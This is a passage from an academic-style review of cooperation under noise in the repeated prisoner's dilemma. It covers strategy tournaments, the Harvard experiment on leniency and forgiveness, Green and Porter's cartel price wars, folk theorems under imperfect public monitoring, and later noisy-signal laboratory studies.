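Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a large tournament 50,000 times with 5 percent noise. DBS won with 2.57 points a move. A neural network trained with noise averaged 2.53, while one of the same type trained without it averaged 2.41. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), DBS came only 12th in the noise-free version of the same tournament, although it was still the best hand-designed program in either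 version.

So that the results would depend less on any one set of entrants, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew thousands of sets at random from 195 programs. In 1,150 tournaments with error rates up to 10 percent, DBS's median finish was first place. Grim made the top 15 in a smaller set of noisy tournaments in which the game also had up to a 10 percent chance of ending after each move, but DBS did not, presumably because it had too little time to learn about its opponents. No program did well in every kind of tournament.

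### Generous to whom?

Glynatsi and colleagues found that programs that cooperated more tended to rank higher without noise but lower with it, and that the two correlations were about equally strong. Yet they recommend more generous programs when there is noise. The earlier tournaments contain the same apparent contradiction.

Much of the explanation lies in who benefits from the generosity. A large field contains programs, such as grim, that keep punishing after a defection, so any cooperation with them after an accidental defection is wasted. It also contains programs that seldom punish, which a rule can exploit with little retaliation. A winner that defects against both groups will cooperate less than average overall, even if it is very forgiving towards partners willing to resume cooperation. The advice to cooperate slightly less than the field therefore applies to total cooperation across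 many opponents and is a poor guide to how to treat any one of them.

Consistent with this account, winners of noisy tournaments typically cooperated again about half the time after a round in which only their partner had defected, whereas a noticeable group of winners of noise-free tournaments never did. A rate of one half is above the maximum of one third for generous TFT under these payoffs, but many of the leading programs use more of the game's history and can stop being generous to a partner that exploits it. Indiscriminate generosity appears less successful, since across all programs, those that cooperated more often after such a round tended to rank lower, with or without noise.

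*Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bendor, 1993) describes a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit when monitoring is imperfect. Generous entries did well in Bendor's earlier tournament with Kramer and Stout, which suggests that enough of their partners responded well to generosity. In the revived 1980 field, many programs could not recover from an error, so generosity towards them brought less in return.

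### From programs to people and companies

A tournament can show how a rule performs against a known set of opponents and can expose weaknesses its designer missed. The results don't show how common those opponents are among people or companies, because the mix depends on who entered or on which programs volunteers added to a library. In the 2005 competition, three participants supplied 60 of the 165 programs, and defections by their slave programs lowered the share of rounds with mutual cooperation from 31 to 13 percent.

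The scoring method may not suit real rivalries either. A program that does badly against one opponent can make up for it against dozens of others, but a company with two or three rivals can't. Rapoport and colleagues split Axelrod's first field into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. TFT won in only 11 percent of all possible groupings, while the original runner-up won in 30 percent. They doubt that the original results justify general policy advice. Programs in these tournaments also lack options that people and companies often have, such as explaining an accident, asking for an inspection or renegotiating.

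Axelrod's policy advice was more lenient than TFT. He recommended responding promptly to a breach, but thought that a response slightly smaller than the provocation would often make cooperation more stable. In one example he discussed, the United States would move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. His tournaments couldn't test this advice directly, because a program could only cooperate or defect.

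## Leniency and forgiveness in laboratory play

Paid participants in an experiment choose their own strategies, whereas a tournament's entrants and organisers decide which strategies are present. Researchers can then estimate how well each participant's choice does against the resulting mix. Much of the laboratory support for lenient and forgiving play comes from the Harvard experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, which assigned each participant to one of six treatments. Four treatments kept the error rate at 1/8 and varied the benefit-cost ratio from 1.5 to 4. The other two kept the ratio at 4 and lowered the error rate to 1/16 or zero. Participants could not tell whether a partner's defection was an accident.

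Participants usually played about eleven games. The computer arranged the pairings so that a participant's play in one game could not affect a later partner, even indirectly. The screen labelled the moves A and B and did not mention cooperation. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and participants earned $22 on average, including a $10 show-up fee.

The table gives the results for the last four games of each session, when participants had some experience.

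| b/c | Error rate | Participants | Cooperation, round 1 | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation rises most between b/c = 1.5, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and b/c = 2, where cooperative equilibria exist. It does not rise further beyond b/c = 2.5.

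In experiments without noise, people cooperate more when cooperation is the better choice even if the partner is fairly unlikely to cooperate. The minimum likelihood that makes cooperation the better choice explains little here. The payoffs that Fudenberg and colleagues calculated for TFT and permanent defection imply that TFT is better if the partner's chance of playing TFT is above about 52 percent at b/c = 2, 35 percent at 2.5 and 17 percent at 4. Yet about three quarters of participants cooperated in the first round in all three treatments.

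Errors in one move out of sixteen did not reduce cooperation, but errors in one out of eight reduced it by about 20 percentage points.

### The benefit of the doubt

To measure leniency, Fudenberg and colleagues looked at every case in which both players had cooperated until one defected in the previous round. The leniency rate is how often the other player still cooperated. With b/c of 2 or more and an error rate of 1/8, it was about two thirds. In comparable games without errors, it was between 13 and 42 percent. For b/c = 1.5, the manuscript gives 17 percent in the text and 29 percent in a table, both less than half the rate at b/c = 2.

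It was more reasonable to treat a partner's first defection as an accident if the partner had already cooperated. At b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, an estimated 23 percent of participants always defected. If everyone else intended to cooperate in both of the first two rounds, a defection in the first round had a 32 percent chance of being an accident. The chance rose to 77 percent if the partner cooperated in the first round and defected in the second, because a permanent defector would have cooperated in the first round only by mistake.

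The same reasoning may explain why participants were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, a result that surprised Fudenberg and colleagues. Accidents were rarer at 1/16, but so were permanent defectors, at about 5 percent. A defection after one round of cooperation was therefore an accident about 95 percent of the time. The difference in leniency is only marginally significant, though, so it could be due to chance.

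Forgiveness is harder to measure. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated how often players returned to cooperating after defecting in the previous round, counting only those who had started by cooperating and had at some point cooperated while their partner defected. This forgiveness rate never exceeded one third at an error rate of 1/8. But it includes rounds in which the partner was still defecting, when even tit-for-tat would not return to cooperation, so it probably understates how willing people were to forgive a partner who had stopped defecting.

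### Which strategies people used

The next table gives the percentage of participants using each strategy, according to the frequency estimation method described earlier. It omits nine of the 20 candidate strategies because none of them had a share clearly above zero at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | b/c 1.5, error 1/8 | b/c 2, error 1/8 | b/c 2.5, error 1/8 | b/c 4, error 1/8 | b/c 4, error 1/16 | b/c 4, no error |
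|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| TFT | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| TFT with two rounds of punishment | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| TF2T | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| TF2T with two rounds of punishment | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| Grim | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Grim with two strikes | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
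| Grim with three strikes | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
| Defect first, then TFT | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

No more than 30 percent of participants used any one strategy in any of the four treatments with the higher error rate. Standard errors reach 8 percentage points in those treatments and 10 in the other two, so the estimates for broad groups of strategies are more reliable than those for individual strategies.

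As cooperation became more valuable, leniency became common before forgiveness did. When b/c rose from 1.5 to 2, the combined share of lenient strategies (including unconditional cooperation) jumped from 18 to 62 percent, then stayed about the same at higher ratios. Forgiving strategies were no more common at b/c = 2 than at 1.5. Nearly half the participants at b/c = 2 used grim with two or three strikes, which never forgives. Forgiving strategies spread only at higher ratios, reaching 57 percent at b/c = 4.

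Noise also made people consider earlier moves. At both positive error rates, participants' choices depended on their partner's moves in both of the previous two rounds. Without errors, Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant effect of the earlier of those moves. They also applied their list of strategies to data from earlier experiments without noise. Across those experiments and their own games without noise, lenient strategies that need a longer memory had a combined share of 13 percent, compared with 57 percent in the games with noise.

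Theories that allow only strategies based on the last round therefore miss much of what people do. Evolutionary models with that restriction predict defection at b/c = 2 and 2.5, but participants cooperated in about half of rounds at 2 and about three fifths at 2.5.

### What leniency earned

Fudenberg and colleagues compared the strategies' earnings by simulating games between the strategies and weighting the results by their estimated shares. The table gives the expected points per game at an error rate of 1/8.

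| Strategy | b/c 1.5 | b/c 2 | b/c 2.5 | b/c 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| TFT | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| TF2T | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| TF2T with two rounds of punishment | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 0.90 | 8.44 | 14.53 | 29.56 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim with two strikes | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
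| Grim with three strikes | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

At b/c = 4, TF2T earns the most of any strategy that participants used. (A few strategies that open with a defection would have earned slightly more in some treatments, but hardly anyone tried them.) TF2T earns 41 percent more than permanent defection, 24 percent more than grim, and only 2 percent (about two cents a game) more than TFT. TF2T and TFT earn nearly the same at b/c = 2.5, and TFT earns very slightly more at b/c = 2. The simulations treat the estimated shares as exact, so a somewhat different mix of partners could reverse differences this small.

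The experiment is strong evidence against grim when cooperation is valuable, but weak evidence against TFT. At b/c = 4, most of the gain over grim comes from having either leniency or forgiveness. Grim has neither and earns 23.99. TFT is forgiving but not lenient and earns 29.01, while three strikes is lenient but not forgiving and earns 29.23. TF2T has both and earns 29.67, less than a point more than TFT or three strikes. The three-strikes rule may do better in these games of about eight rounds than it would in longer ones, since two cooperative players will seldom have three bad rounds in a row before the game ends. Over hundreds of rounds they almost certainly would, and they would then defect for good.

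TFT also does well partly because its partners are lenient. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, at b/c = 4 a TFT player expects 30.55 points against another TFT player and 3.19 against a permanent defector. To average 29.01 in the actual mix of strategies, a TFT player must average almost 37 points against everyone except the permanent defectors. That is well above what it would earn against another TFT player, because lenient partners do not retaliate when a TFT player punishes them once, so the retaliation often stops there.

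TFT would have earned more than TF2T if permanent defectors had made up more than roughly 40 percent of the population instead of 23 percent and the mix of other strategies had stayed the same. Against a permanent defector, TF2T earns about two points a game less than TFT because it is slower to start defecting and more often returns to cooperation after the defector cooperates by accident. Against the other participants at b/c = 4, TF2T earns about a point and a half more than TFT.

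At b/c = 1.5 the ranking reverses. Permanent defection earns the most, followed by grim, and each step towards leniency from TFT to TF2T to tit-for-three-tats lowers the payoff. Unconditional cooperators lose points. At b/c = 2, the two best strategies in use are two-strike and three-strike grim, which are lenient but unforgiving. The claim that people should be both slow to punish and quick to forgive describes the results only at b/c of 2.5 and above.

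Participants' real earnings agree with the simulations. Fudenberg and colleagues compared participants whose play best fitted permanent defection with everyone else. At b/c = 4, the defectors earned 0.91 points a round less than the others, and at 2.5 they earned 0.40 less. The difference was not significant at b/c = 2, and at 1.5 the defectors earned 0.11 more.

### Why TF2T is not an equilibrium

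TF2T did well against the mix of strategies in the laboratory, but if everybody used it, a player could gain by defecting. In the game with b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, choosing to defect once brings an average immediate gain of 1.5 points. A TF2T partner retaliates only if the player's next move is also a defection, which happens by accident one time in eight if the player means to cooperate from then on. The retaliation lasts one round, and the player loses 6 points on average. After allowing for the chances that an error would have reversed the first choice anyway and that the game ends before the retaliation, the expected loss is about 0.4 points, well below the gain from defecting. Against a TF2T partner, alternating between defection and cooperation earns more than playing TF2T at every benefit-cost ratio in the experiment.

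Raising the value of cooperation would not solve the problem. A TF2T player responds only to its partner's actions, so its own past defections don't help predict what it will do next. If b/c is high enough to make cooperation the best reply before the partner has defected, cooperation is still the best reply after the partner has defected twice. A player would then do better to skip the punishment that TF2T requires.

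Grim with two strikes can be an equilibrium because a second bad round lowers the players' expected points much more than the first. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that two players using it at b/c = 4 each expect about 34.1 points at the start of a game, 29.4 after one bad round, and 6 once permanent defection has begun. Deliberately defecting in the first round would bring a player 32.9, less than the 34.1 expected from following the strategy.

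Without errors, the same rule would not be an equilibrium. The first defection would go unpunished, so a player could earn 50 points by defecting once instead of 48 by cooperating throughout. Noise makes that defection risky, because an error in the next round might trigger permanent defection. In this game, the rule is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 percent.

Participants were evidently not playing an equilibrium. Only about 5 percent used grim with two strikes at b/c = 4, and the mix included strategies with very different earnings. A lenient strategy could do well because few participants had learned to exploit it, but more might learn to with experience.

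### Why nobody used win-stay-lose-shift

Win-stay-lose-shift is also an equilibrium at b/c = 4, though not at the lower ratios. Two players using it would expect 35.1 points each, more than two TFT players or two players of grim with two strikes. Fudenberg and colleagues chose the payoffs partly to give it a fair chance, but its estimated share was zero in all four treatments with the higher error rate.

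Players were right to avoid this rule. Against the actual mix of strategies at b/c = 4, it would have earned 25.36 points, over four fewer than TF2T. The rule works only when partners use it too, and permanent defectors and grim players who had stopped cooperating would have exploited it.

An earlier experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski seemed to show that people use win-stay-lose-shift. Under that rule, a player who defects while their partner cooperates will defect again, and the participants usually did. But Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the participants also rarely cooperated after both players had defected, when a win-stay-lose-shift player always would. Some kind of grim strategy fits that behaviour better.

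### Defecting at a loss

The participants who always defected at b/c = 4 are harder to explain. They made up nearly a quarter of that treatment and earned almost 30 percent less than they would have with TF2T. Fudenberg and colleagues think they had cooperated too little to learn what cooperation was worth. Across all games in that treatment, 16 percent of participants defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds.

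Permanent defection is the best reply if everyone else defects no matter what. A participant who starts with this belief and always defects will see partners give up on cooperation, which seems to confirm it. When a partner does cooperate, it may look like one of the computer's errors. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to their beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong only about situations the player's own choices never bring about. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that noise can sustain this for a while, even if it would eventually break down. Grim players may have made a similar mistake, since someone who never lets a defection pass cannot see how often cooperation would have resumed.

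Most participants responded to experience. On average across the treatments with the higher error rate, they cooperated in the first round 72 percent of the time if their previous partner had started by cooperating, and 65 percent if that partner had started by defecting. The stubborn defectors did not respond in this way. Eleven games may have been too few for them to adjust, and at b/c = 2 first-round cooperation was still rising as the session went on.

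### Strategy or kindness?

People might let a defection pass out of kindness rather than because it pays. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested this in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* with the 278 participants who had played at an error rate of 1/8. After the repeated games, each participant received $6 and could give any part of it to a stranger who would otherwise get nothing. Economists call this a dictator game and use the gift as a measure of altruism. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

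Givers were no more lenient than people who kept everything. They did cooperate more at b/c = 1.5, by an estimated 16 percentage points, but at the higher ratios the estimated difference was 4 points and not statistically significant. Altruism may therefore help explain why some people cooperated when it lost them money, but it does not seem to explain profitable cooperation. At b/c of 2 and above, people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely than givers to defect permanently, so they apparently understood that cooperation was profitable.

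The questionnaire supports the same conclusion. Participants rated four possible reasons for cooperating in different situations, including when they had just cooperated and their partner had defected. A large majority rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the partner, doing the right thing and not upsetting the partner. Those who were more inclined to attribute an unprovoked defection to error also cooperated more, but givers were no more inclined than others to make that attribution. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, found that players cooperated more when they could see each other's intentions.

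Dreber and colleagues also asked whether a dislike of unequal payoffs could explain the results. They used Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's standard model, in which people dislike earning more than their partner but dislike earning less much more strongly. Lenient strategies do badly in this model, presumably because a lenient player risks falling behind a partner who keeps defecting. A simpler model in which people value their partner's earnings could explain the cooperation at b/c = 1.5, but it predicts too much cooperation when returns are high.

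The evidence against altruism as an explanation is weaker for forgiveness than for leniency. At b/c = 1.5, participants who gave something forgave more often. In the other three treatments, whether someone gave anything did not predict forgiveness, but the amount given did. Even for leniency, the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest effect of altruism. Participants also made their gifts after the repeated games, and at b/c of 2 and above, those who had earned more gave more. Adjusting for earnings did not change the results for cooperation.

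If leniency is mainly strategic, people should be less lenient when leniency no longer benefits them, as they were at b/c = 1.5. This is probably more relevant to companies or governments than evidence of kindness would be, since they can see that tolerating an occasional accident is in their interest without feeling any goodwill towards a rival.

### What the replication tested

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. They published each analysis plan in advance and chose samples large enough to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18, including the Harvard experiment, produced a significant effect in the original direction.

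The project tested one main result from each paper. For the Harvard experiment, this was the difference in overall cooperation with noise between b/c = 1.5 and b/c = 2, which were 32 and 49 percent in the original. *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022), a later statistical analysis of the project, reports a standardised effect of 0.31 in the original and 0.34 in the replication. The result replicated unusually well, since the average replicated effect across all 18 experiments was only about two thirds of the original size.

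The replication makes it much more credible that people cooperate more in a noisy game when cooperation can be an equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues did not set out to test how often participants left a first defection unpunished, how often they forgave, or which strategies earned the most. They also did not repeat the treatment with b/c = 4, where TF2T had its small lead over TFT.

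## How the quality of public signals affects cooperation

In the Harvard experiment, both players could see which of them had defected, but not whether the defection was an accident. Many public signals are vaguer. A low market price may mean that a cartel member has secretly overproduced, or only that customers bought less. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, built on Stigler's work to show how a cartel could survive when its members have only such ambiguous evidence.

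### Price wars that nobody caused

In one model, firms choose how much to produce and see the market price, but not one another's output or the state of demand. They agree to restrict output and share high profits as long as the market price stays above a trigger price. When it falls below, they all return to competitive output for a fixed period before restricting it again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the immediate gain.

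In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if low prices did not trigger a war, overproducing would become profitable and the restraint would end. Once a war has begun, no firm gains by holding back alone, because competitive output is its best response to the others' competitive output.

Green and Porter give an example in which, in any normal week, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger and starting a ten-week price war. The cartel then has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time at war. The firms can lose less profit to these wars by restricting output slightly less than a monopolist would. This makes cheating less tempting, so shorter or less frequent wars are enough to deter it.

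The example's numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. Later evidence is less favourable to the model. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) describes a 1994 reanalysis in which Ellison found that the estimated punishments were too weak to deter cheating. He also found signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur in the model, so cheating may have set off some of the railways' price wars.

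### The cost of not knowing who did it

A two-signal example in *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) shows why such punishment is wasteful. A good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if only one defects and 0.1 if both defect. When only one defects, the probability is the same whichever player it is.

Suppose the payoffs match the Harvard game at b/c = 4, where mutual cooperation is worth 6 points a round and defecting gains a player 2 more. Defecting raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.2. A bad signal must therefore reduce each player's expected future payoff by at least 20 points to deter defection, since 0.1 × 20 = 2. But two players who always cooperate still get a bad signal in one round out of ten, so each loses an average of 2 points a round, a third of the value of cooperation. Being more patient does not reduce this loss.

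The loss would be much smaller if the signal identified a suspect. A cartel could then cut the suspect's share of output and raise everyone else's, leaving total profit unchanged. Green and Porter rule this out by assuming that firms cannot single out one suspect for punishment.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when this kind of targeting is possible. A folk theorem describes which payoffs sufficiently patient players can reach in equilibrium. With perfect monitoring, they can reach almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. With noisy public signals, the central condition is that some combination of actions lets the players tell any two players' deviations apart, meaning that no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other.

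A 2005 summary, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)*, distinguishes three versions of the theorem. In the first, sufficiently patient players can reach any payoffs that are better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium, such as mutual defection, if they can tell deviations apart for every combination of definite actions. The second version reaches the same conclusion if players can tell deviations apart for just one combination, which may include random choices, and the signals for that combination also distinguish each player's own possible actions from one another. The third version extends the result to lower payoffs, which allows harsher punishments, but requires each player's actions to be distinguishable for every combination of definite actions.

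The second version usually applies if there are at least as many possible signals as any two players have actions between them. A two-player prisoner's dilemma therefore needs four signals, more than the two-signal example has. A market price, by contrast, can take many values. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin say that Green and Porter's equilibria are necessarily inefficient only because all firms behave alike. If the firms' behaviour may differ even slightly, the folk theorem holds again. Inefficiency is thus unavoidable when players cannot tell from the signals who deviated, but not merely because the signals are noisy.

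### Patience and detectability

The folk theorem holds the signal fixed and lets players become as patient as necessary. Real rivals have limited patience, so they need to know how much worse a signal they could tolerate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

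The first term, δ/(1 − δ), is the expected number of further rounds. Payoff variance appears because rewards and punishments work only by making a player's payoff vary. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a signal about one player that is wrong with probability ε, the detectability of defecting is

(1 − 2ε)² / [ε(1 − ε)].

This is about 7.1 at ε = 0.1, 1.3 at ε = 0.25 and 0.17 at ε = 0.4. If the payoff variance stays the same, nine further rounds with a 10 percent error rate can deter as large a gain as 48 at 25 percent or 384 at 40 percent. For North and South, who check on each other monthly, 384 rounds take 32 years. Because of the square root, four times as many further rounds can deter at most twice the gain.

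Cooperation is impossible if detectability is low enough relative to the players' impatience. This is true whether signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and advises each player what to do. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse, that if monitoring is public, with a separate signal about each player, and impatience is small enough relative to detectability, the players can reach any payoffs that are better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium.

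So more frequent checks may not help. If North and South divided each month into days, they would be more patient from one round to the next, but each day's signal would contain less evidence. Reacting to each weak signal could even make matters worse by setting off too many punishments. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested this in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, using a laboratory market in which two firms saw only a noisy price. They varied how long the firms had to wait before changing output. Being able to react quickly, which should help firms collude when monitoring is perfect, did not help them collude in this market.

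Deviations are also usually harder to detect in larger groups. If a public signal reflects only the group's total behaviour, one member among hundreds barely affects it. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) shows that when signals reveal little enough about any single player, every equilibrium of the repeated game has players acting in each round much as they would in a one-shot game. Cooperation is easier to sustain in a small industry with a few identifiable firms.

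### An experiment with five levels of noise

In a repeated game with 240 students at Ohio State University, Aoyagi and Fréchette tested how people respond to worsening public signals. Two players who both cooperated earned 25 points each, and two who both defected earned 16 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 28, while the cooperator earned 15. Cooperating therefore lowered a player's own payoff by 1 to 3 points and raised the partner's by 10 to 12. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9.

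After each round, both players saw the same number. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, but a random disturbance could move it above or below that average. The experiment varied the size of the disturbance across treatments, including one with no disturbance and one with no signal. In a further control, participants saw their partner's action exactly but changed partners after every round.

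Points depended on the players' actions, not on the noise, and participants learned their points only when a game ended. More noise therefore made the signals less reliable evidence of rivals' actions without changing the payoffs.

The table shows payoffs as a percentage of the gain from full cooperation over mutual defection and leaves out each session's early games. The equivalent error rate is the error rate of a good-or-bad signal with the same detectability as the actual signal, calculated with Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula. The theoretical maximum applies to equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy and respond only to the public signal.

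| Treatment | Standard deviation of noise | Equivalent error rate | Theoretical maximum | Payoff achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Low noise | 1.4 | 15% | 95% | 77% |
| Medium noise | 5.7 | 39% | 49% | 70% |
| High noise | 14.1 | 45% | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | – | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| New partner every round | – | – | 0% | 42% |

Participants' payoffs fell by a statistically significant amount at each step from no noise to high noise. The theoretical maximum fell much more steeply, and payoffs were below it when the signal was good and above it when the signal was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that random slips could explain both results, because slips set off needless punishments when players mostly cooperate and produce some cooperation when they mostly defect. The game's payoffs also encouraged players to cooperate, since even participants who changed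 partners every round achieved 42 percent of the gain from cooperation.

Average payoffs were nearly identical across treatments in the first game. As participants gained experience, payoffs rose in the three treatments where theory allows cooperation and fell in the other three. By the last game, 85 percent of participants cooperated in the opening round in the treatments where payoffs rose, compared with 41 percent where they fell. A test of inexperienced players would therefore have underestimated the importance of the signal.

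### How participants used the signal

Except with medium noise, a simple rule described behaviour about as well as more complicated ones: cooperate if the latest signal is above some threshold, and otherwise defect. One good signal was enough to bring participants back to cooperation, so they were not following the grim strategy. They also did not follow a version of Green and Porter's price wars in which punishment lasts exactly one round whatever the signal.

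Participants set the threshold low, which makes this more lenient than the strict reciprocity it resembles. With low noise, the fitted threshold for someone who opened every game by cooperating was about 15.4, below the average signal after mutual defection. When both players cooperate, the signal falls that low only about once in 200 rounds. The part of the threshold common to all participants fell further as noise increased. A continuous signal thus lets players be lenient without remembering earlier rounds, because they can ignore slightly bad signals and react only to very bad ones.

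When a signal can only be good or bad, players can judge each other more accurately by counting signals over several periods. *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016) used a binary signal and considered players who keep a running count of good and bad signals. Suppose South gets a monthly signal about North that is wrong a quarter of the time, and South retaliates only after at least six bad signals in ten months. The chance of a false alarm is 2 percent if North keeps its promise throughout, and the chance of missing a violation is 8 percent if North breaks it throughout. If South relied on a single month's signal, the chance of either error would be 25 percent. However, South may wait most of a year before responding, and North could build a good record and then cheat for a few months without triggering retaliation.

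Embrey and colleagues also studied whether players would carry out punishments that hurt both sides. An efficient agreement may depend on a threat that both players would rather drop when the time comes. Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would never both want to replace its punishments. In Green and Porter's model, firms are tempted to call off a price war because they all know that nobody cheated.

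Players who count failures before punishing do not always forgive. Kloosterman (2020), in *Repeated partnerships with multiple equilibria and imperfect monitoring*, studied partners who could work or shirk on a series of joint projects. Participants tolerated the first failures but switched to permanent shirking after enough of them, like the Harvard participants who used grim with two or three strikes. Effort therefore declined over time in every treatment. This decline is striking because the games had a fixed length and mutual effort was an equilibrium even in a single round.

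### When the payoffs are noisy

Noise can interfere with learning even when it hides nothing about the partner. In 2006, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth added randomness to the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma but let players see each other's past moves exactly. Participants learned to cooperate more slowly in the repeated game. A move that pays off only some of the time is harder to recognise as a good one, and a partner who is slow to learn makes cooperation less rewarding. Aoyagi and Fréchette avoided this effect by not showing payoffs during a game.

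*Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) combined noisy payoffs with hidden actions. The 80 participants at Purdue University played with a continuation probability of 0.9. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 points and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector got 60 and the partner 13. In the noisy treatment, each player's payoff also rose or fell at random by up to 24 points. Participants had to infer their partner's action from their own payoff and a rough indication of their partner's payoff. Because each player saw different information, this was strictly speaking private monitoring.

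Cooperation averaged 68 percent without noise and 40 percent with it. The two groups started at about the same level, 57 and 61 percent in the very first round, but by the last three games cooperation was 68 percent without noise and 37 percent with it. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy without noise, and permanent defection was the most common with it. Tit-for-two-tats accounted for 22 percent of play in the first three noisy games but had disappeared by the last three.

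Players could have avoided this collapse and sustained full cooperation in equilibrium despite the noise, provided they did not punish on ambiguous evidence. A player who cooperated and received fewer than 24 points could be certain that the partner had defected, because mutual cooperation always gives at least 24 points (48 minus 24). A defection produces such a payoff 73 percent of the time. If both players cooperate until they have this proof and then defect for good, neither ever punishes by mistake, and each expects 480 points over the ten rounds a game lasts on average. Defecting even once would lower a player's expected total to about 341 at best.

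Participants had difficulty inferring what their partner had done. They were wrong about a third of the time when the evidence was ambiguous, and 8 percent of the time even when it was conclusive.

In Evans and Sesmero's study, noise made participants less responsive to their partner's apparent actions, mainly by making them less willing to reward cooperation. After rounds in which they thought their partner had cooperated, participants cooperated 91 percent of the time without noise but only 64 percent with it. They may have distrusted the good signal, or expected their own defection to go unnoticed. After rounds in which they thought their partner had defected, they cooperated about 15 percent of the time with noise and 14 percent without, which gives little support to Evans and Sesmero's conclusion that noise made participants less forgiving.

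### Why a little noise is sometimes harmless

These results seem to conflict with the Harvard experiment, where cooperation was no lower when one move in sixteen had an error than when none did. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that participants sustained cooperation when one signal in ten was wrong, using more lenient strategies than under perfect monitoring.

The conflict is partly about what counts as low noise. By the detectability measure, Aoyagi and Fréchette's low-noise treatment was equivalent to a 15 percent error rate, higher than either rate in the Harvard experiment, yet it reduced payoffs by only about 7 percentage points. The larger losses came at the equivalent of 39 and 45 percent. A decline that is shallow at first and steeper as noise increases would fit both sets of results.

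Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Harvard participants cooperated about 20 points less at an error rate of 1/8, while a less accurate signal did little harm to cooperation at Ohio State. One likely reason is that the Harvard errors changed the actions themselves and so lowered payoffs, while the Ohio State noise affected only the signals. Ohio State participants also gave up less by cooperating, relative to the benefits. Evans and Sesmero also kept average payoffs constant, but individual payoffs varied widely from round to round, which probably slowed learning, as it did in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment.

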